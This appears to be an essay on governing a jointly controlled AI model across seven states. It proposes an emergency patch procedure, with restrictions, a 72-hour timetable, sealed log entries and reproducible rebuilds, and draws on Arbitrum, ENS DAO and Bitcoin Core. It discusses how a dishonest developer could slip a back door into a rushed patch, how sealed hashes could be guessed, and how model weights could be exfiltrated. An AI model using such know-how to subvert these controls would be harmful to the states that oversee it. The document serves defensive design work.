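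A suspiciously late report doesn't prove that State A hid a flaw. A can claim that it found the flaw yesterday, and someone could have backdated or deleted internal records before inspectors saw them. If the other states plant a flaw in a test release and A doesn't report it, they can't tell whether A hid it or missed it.

AI makes it harder to define what counts as keeping a vulnerability secret. Suppose state A has the source code and a model that could find a serious flaw in an afternoon, but has not yet run the search. A can truthfully declare that it knows of no flaw and then find one later the same day.

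## Patching in an emergency

When a state reports a serious flaw, the members cannot wait 60 days for a routine update. The routine procedure would also reveal the flaw, because anyone who compares the old source code with the proposed version can see what the developer fixed. Hiding the source and skipping most of the review would fix the flaw sooner, but it would also give a dishonest developer a very good opportunity to add a back door. Such a developer might even report a real flaw in order to supply the repair.

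The laboratory can reduce this conflict by taking the jointly held model offline until it is patched. A hospital has to keep its computers running during repairs, but the laboratory's members would mostly lose computing time if the model were unavailable for three days. No group of states has patched jointly controlled AI software in an emergency, so the procedure here is a design for the invented laboratory.

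### Restrict first, repair afterwards

A restriction needs few signatures because it only turns something off. For example, the key servers might stop releasing shares, end the hourly renewals or refuse one type of request. A code change needs many signatures because the new instructions could do anything, including widen access to the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would also let approval depend on other conditions, which could include a declared emergency.

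The states should write and review the switches in advance, so that using one to disable a feature doesn't install any new code. The list of features that can be disabled must leave out anything that protects the model, such as the signature check.

Three states can already stop the laboratory by withholding their key shares, so a formal restriction would be faster only with a lower threshold. Any two states might be able to impose a restriction for 72 hours. It would then lapse unless three states withheld their shares.

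ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, gives its security council a power that can only restrict. Four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal. ENS DAO warns that somebody who took over the whole council could cancel every transaction, including any attempt to remove the council's power. To guard against this, anyone can remove that power after two years.

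States could misuse a restriction in the same way. Suppose F has booked the servers for a long training run, and its rivals D and E report a danger the evening before. F loses three days, and at first nobody can tell their report from an honest warning. The restriction mechanism could also contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie think one bloc should not design the guarantee processor for another bloc's chips, partly because deliberate flaws in the processor's licensing mechanism might let the designer restrict those chips unexpectedly.

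Limiting how many restrictions each state can join would contain the damage. With a limit of two a year, D and E could together stop the laboratory for six days a year, and all seven states could stop it for at most 21. If reviewers find no flaw, F could get its lost time back from D's and E's allocations. A harsher penalty might deter states from giving honest warnings.

Requiring extra signatures on an emergency code change can partly make up for the weeks of review it skips. An update to the model servers normally needs five signatures, so an emergency update might need six. The key servers' software should still need all seven. Each state has its own key server at home and can switch it off without asking anyone.

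### A 72-hour timetable

Suppose state D discovers that a malformed request makes version 5 of the model program write decrypted weights to an ordinary error file, which technicians in state A can read. D and three other states chosen by lot see the patch's source code first. A is excluded from the draw because it gains most from the flaw.

| Hours | Stage | What happens | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
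| 0–1 | Notice | D alerts all seven duty officers at once, naming only the component | If no second state supports D within an hour, the emergency procedure ends |
| 1–2 | Restriction | Two states sign, and the key servers stop releasing shares and renewing authorisations | If a server is still running the model at hour 2, the states treat it as a possible theft |
| 2–14 | Patch | D gives the details to the four reading states and the developer, who writes the repair | If the repair changes a second component or more than 200 lines, it becomes a routine update |
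| 14–30 | Review and rebuild | The four states read the changes, and at least three rebuild the program and compare sealed hashes | If any two hashes differ, the release waits until somebody explains why |
| 30–31 | Sealed log entry | The developer logs the program's hash and a seal on the hidden source | If fewer than six witnesses countersign, nobody installs the program |
| 31–36 | Signatures | The states sign permission to install, but not yet to run the real model | If fewer than six sign, the repair becomes a routine update |
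| 36–60 | Installation | State A updates 25 servers, tests them for four hours with a dummy model, then updates the other 1,225 | If any of the 25 fails, installation stops |
| 60–66 | Fleet attestation | Every state's verifier checks a fresh report from every server | A server that fails gets no key, and if more than 25 fail, all of them wait |
| 66–72 | Source disclosure | All seven states receive the source, and the three that had not seen it read and rebuild it | If the source doesn't match the seal or the program, no state releases a share |
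| By day 30 | Ratification | The states complete a full review, and five sign to make the version permanent | Without five signatures, the version expires |

The timetable omits the three-day wait that normally follows a log entry, so the signatures at hour 36 permit only installation. The new program does not receive the decryption key until every member has had a chance to read its source code. Until then, a malicious program could still try to damage the servers' firmware, but it could not decrypt the weights to steal them.

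An emergency patch initially needs three rebuilds, whereas a routine release needs five. With the same 0.1 chance of compromising each state's build machine, an intruder has a one in 1,000 chance of controlling all three, compared with about one in 5,700 under the routine rule. The later rebuilds make up for this added risk before the model runs again. In return, the emergency rule makes false alarms rare. With only one component to rebuild and a 0.5% chance of a harmless mismatch each time, three rebuilds produce a false alarm in about 1.5% of emergencies.

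Two hostile states can refuse to sign, but then either the laboratory stays restricted or the repair goes through the routine procedure, which needs five signatures. Once the 72 hours are up, the laboratory restarts with the flaw still in it unless at least three states are worried enough to withhold their shares.

If the full review finds a problem in version 6, rollback protection blocks a return to version 5, so the developer has to write version 7. The states may need another restriction in the meantime.

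### What a sealed entry hides

The log entry seals the source in the same way that the states seal their rebuild results, with a hash and a random number. It might look like this:

```
type:          emergency, source sealed
version:       6 (replaces 5)
component:     model program
program hash:  a70c…e2
source seal:   H(source code, random number) = 5d19…44
open by:       hour 66
```

At hour 66, the developer reveals the source and the random number, and every state checks them against the seal. A match shows that nobody has edited the source since hour 31.

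The random number again stops anyone from testing guesses against the seal, but the program hash could still reveal the repair. The change is small, so a member with the version 5 source could write a thousand plausible repairs, compile each one and check whether any of the hashes match. If that risk is serious, the log should also seal the program hash until installation begins.

Before hour 66, the three states outside the reading group can check only who signed the entry and whether every server is running the same program. They depend on the reading states to know whether the program came from the sealed source, whether that source contains a back door, and whether the reported flaw ever existed. The seal could even cover an empty file. The key servers should therefore reject version 6 automatically if nobody opens the seal on time. Apple's 90-day allowance for publishing its server programs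 would be far too long here.

State A can also work out what changed before the seal opens, because it receives the finished program at hour 36 and can compare it with version 5. The laboratory's own servers should have stopped by then, but the same faulty code may be running elsewhere. If that code comes from a public project such as Linux, the members should delay publication to the rest of the world until the project has a fix.

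### Warning every capital at once

The notice at hour 0 depends on seven governments each having someone who answers, understands the message and has authority to act. The United States and China are trying to build a simpler, two-government version. At their September 2026 summit, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

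Two months later, the channel was not yet operational and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report that VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited on 16 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as producing mostly agreements to continue discussions.

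Much of the work still to be done is administrative. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

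The seven states would have to settle the same points in writing before they start. The Shenzhen talks produced at least one understanding that a duty officer would find hard to apply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

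Prompt notice would also help keep a repair from looking like an attack. If 1,250 servers suddenly stop responding, state F may think A has seized them.

### How Arbitrum and Bitcoin Core handled emergencies

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has emergency rules that resemble the laboratory's. People who hold its tokens vote on software changes, and *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* says the process typically takes at least 42 days. In a security emergency, nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can install any software immediately but must publish a report afterwards.

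Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures for both routine and emergency actions, but emergency actions skip the waiting period that routine ones go through. ChainSecurity, which audited the relevant code, describes a proposal to raise the routine threshold from seven to nine.

The council used this power in April 2026, after a thief took $292 million from the Kelp DAO project. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 21 April, the council temporarily changed a contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), froze about 30,766 units of the currency ether, and restored the original contract in the same operation. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that only a further governance decision can move the money. The freeze probably happened late on 20 April, not late on the 21st as the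 council's post states, because The Block reported it at 12:26 a.m. New York time on the 21st.

Although the council aimed to freeze money, it used new code to move it out of the address the thief controlled. The council could use the same power to move an honest user's money. In the laboratory, an action like this should count as a code change and need six signatures, however narrow its purpose.

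A month later, the council dealt with a flaw that could have stopped token holders from carrying out their decisions. Anyone could send a message that would make the bridge between the two networks give up its right to submit approved proposals. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May says no funds were at risk. The message would also have waited seven days in a queue, and the council could have restored the right afterwards.

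The council learned of the flaw at 00:24 British time on 22 May and installed a patch at 18:50 on 24 May, about 66 hours later. Signing and installing it took only the last 40 minutes. The patch blocked one specific message, left the full repair to a later upgrade, and had no external audit. Under the 72-hour timetable, seven governments would have to do considerably more in almost the same time, so they would probably miss the deadline in the first real emergency.

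Bitcoin Core's developers handled a more dangerous flaw in September 2018 by at first disclosing only part of it. On 17 September they received a report of a bug that could crash computers running Bitcoin, and realised it could also let somebody create bitcoins from nothing. They released a fix the next day but described only the crash, then disclosed the rest on 20 September. The fix had no approval threshold for installation, because each user decides whether to update.

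The repair's source code was public throughout, so users could check and rebuild it, but anyone who studied the change could also work out the more serious effect. If the laboratory described a repair vaguely in public, that might delay outsiders for a day or two, but it would do little against a member state with good engineers and an AI model that can read code.

Rival states also lack the common interest that both groups rely on. *Security Council Members*, a statement of duties for Arbitrum's council, tells members to have the network's best interests at heart and to take part in security drills. Arbitrum DAO says voters should not elect anyone with conflicts of interest that would stop them acting in the DAO's interest, such as affiliation with a direct competitor. In the laboratory, every member competes with the others. Arbitrum's voters can also remove a bad council member, but the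 seven states can't easily remove the state that owns the building.

### Recovering after a possible theft

The timetable is enough only if nobody exploited the flaw before D reported it. If someone may have exploited it, the states need to clean the machines before they create new keys, because a key created on a compromised machine may leak too.

State A first preserves the logs for investigators and reinstalls the software on each affected server, starting with the firmware. The key servers permanently reject version 5. The chip designer then issues new hardware certificates for the repaired firmware, and inspectors record the new processor keys in the register. If an intruder may have extracted a processor's underlying secret, the states have to destroy that processor, because the intruder could also use its new certificate.

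Removing a state's stolen approval key should take effect at once, on that state's signature alone. Registering a new key should be slow and public, so that a thief can't quietly install a replacement. Arbitrum DAO makes council members who change their keys go through waiting periods of eight and three days, plus the network's challenge period. With the seven-day challenge period in the May report, the total is about 18 days. State F could vote with its registered spare key in the meantime.

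The states should also encrypt the weights with a new key, split that key into new shares and erase all the old shares. An intruder who has copied the encrypted weights and three old shares needs two more to decrypt the copy, so it stays unreadable if the states erase the other four in time. If the intruder already has five old shares or the decrypted weights, changing the key protects only future models.

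Deciding whether the weights have been stolen is the hardest part. Network limits can sometimes rule out a theft. If the weights take up one terabyte and the site can send out only 10 megabits a second, a complete copy takes a little over nine days. If version 5 ran for only six days, the site could have sent out at most 65% of the file over the network. If it ran for 90 days, the limit can't rule out a theft. The limit also doesn't rule out a technician copying the weights to a memory card, and an intruder might compress the weights or want only part of them.

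The states should therefore set a deadline for the investigation and agree beforehand on what happens if it is inconclusive. Under a cautious rule, they would treat the model as copied unless five states accept the evidence that it wasn't. This default shouldn't count as a finding against any member, or state A would have a strong reason to obstruct the investigation. The states can keep using the model, but they should plan their defences as if somebody outside the agreement can run it without their approval.
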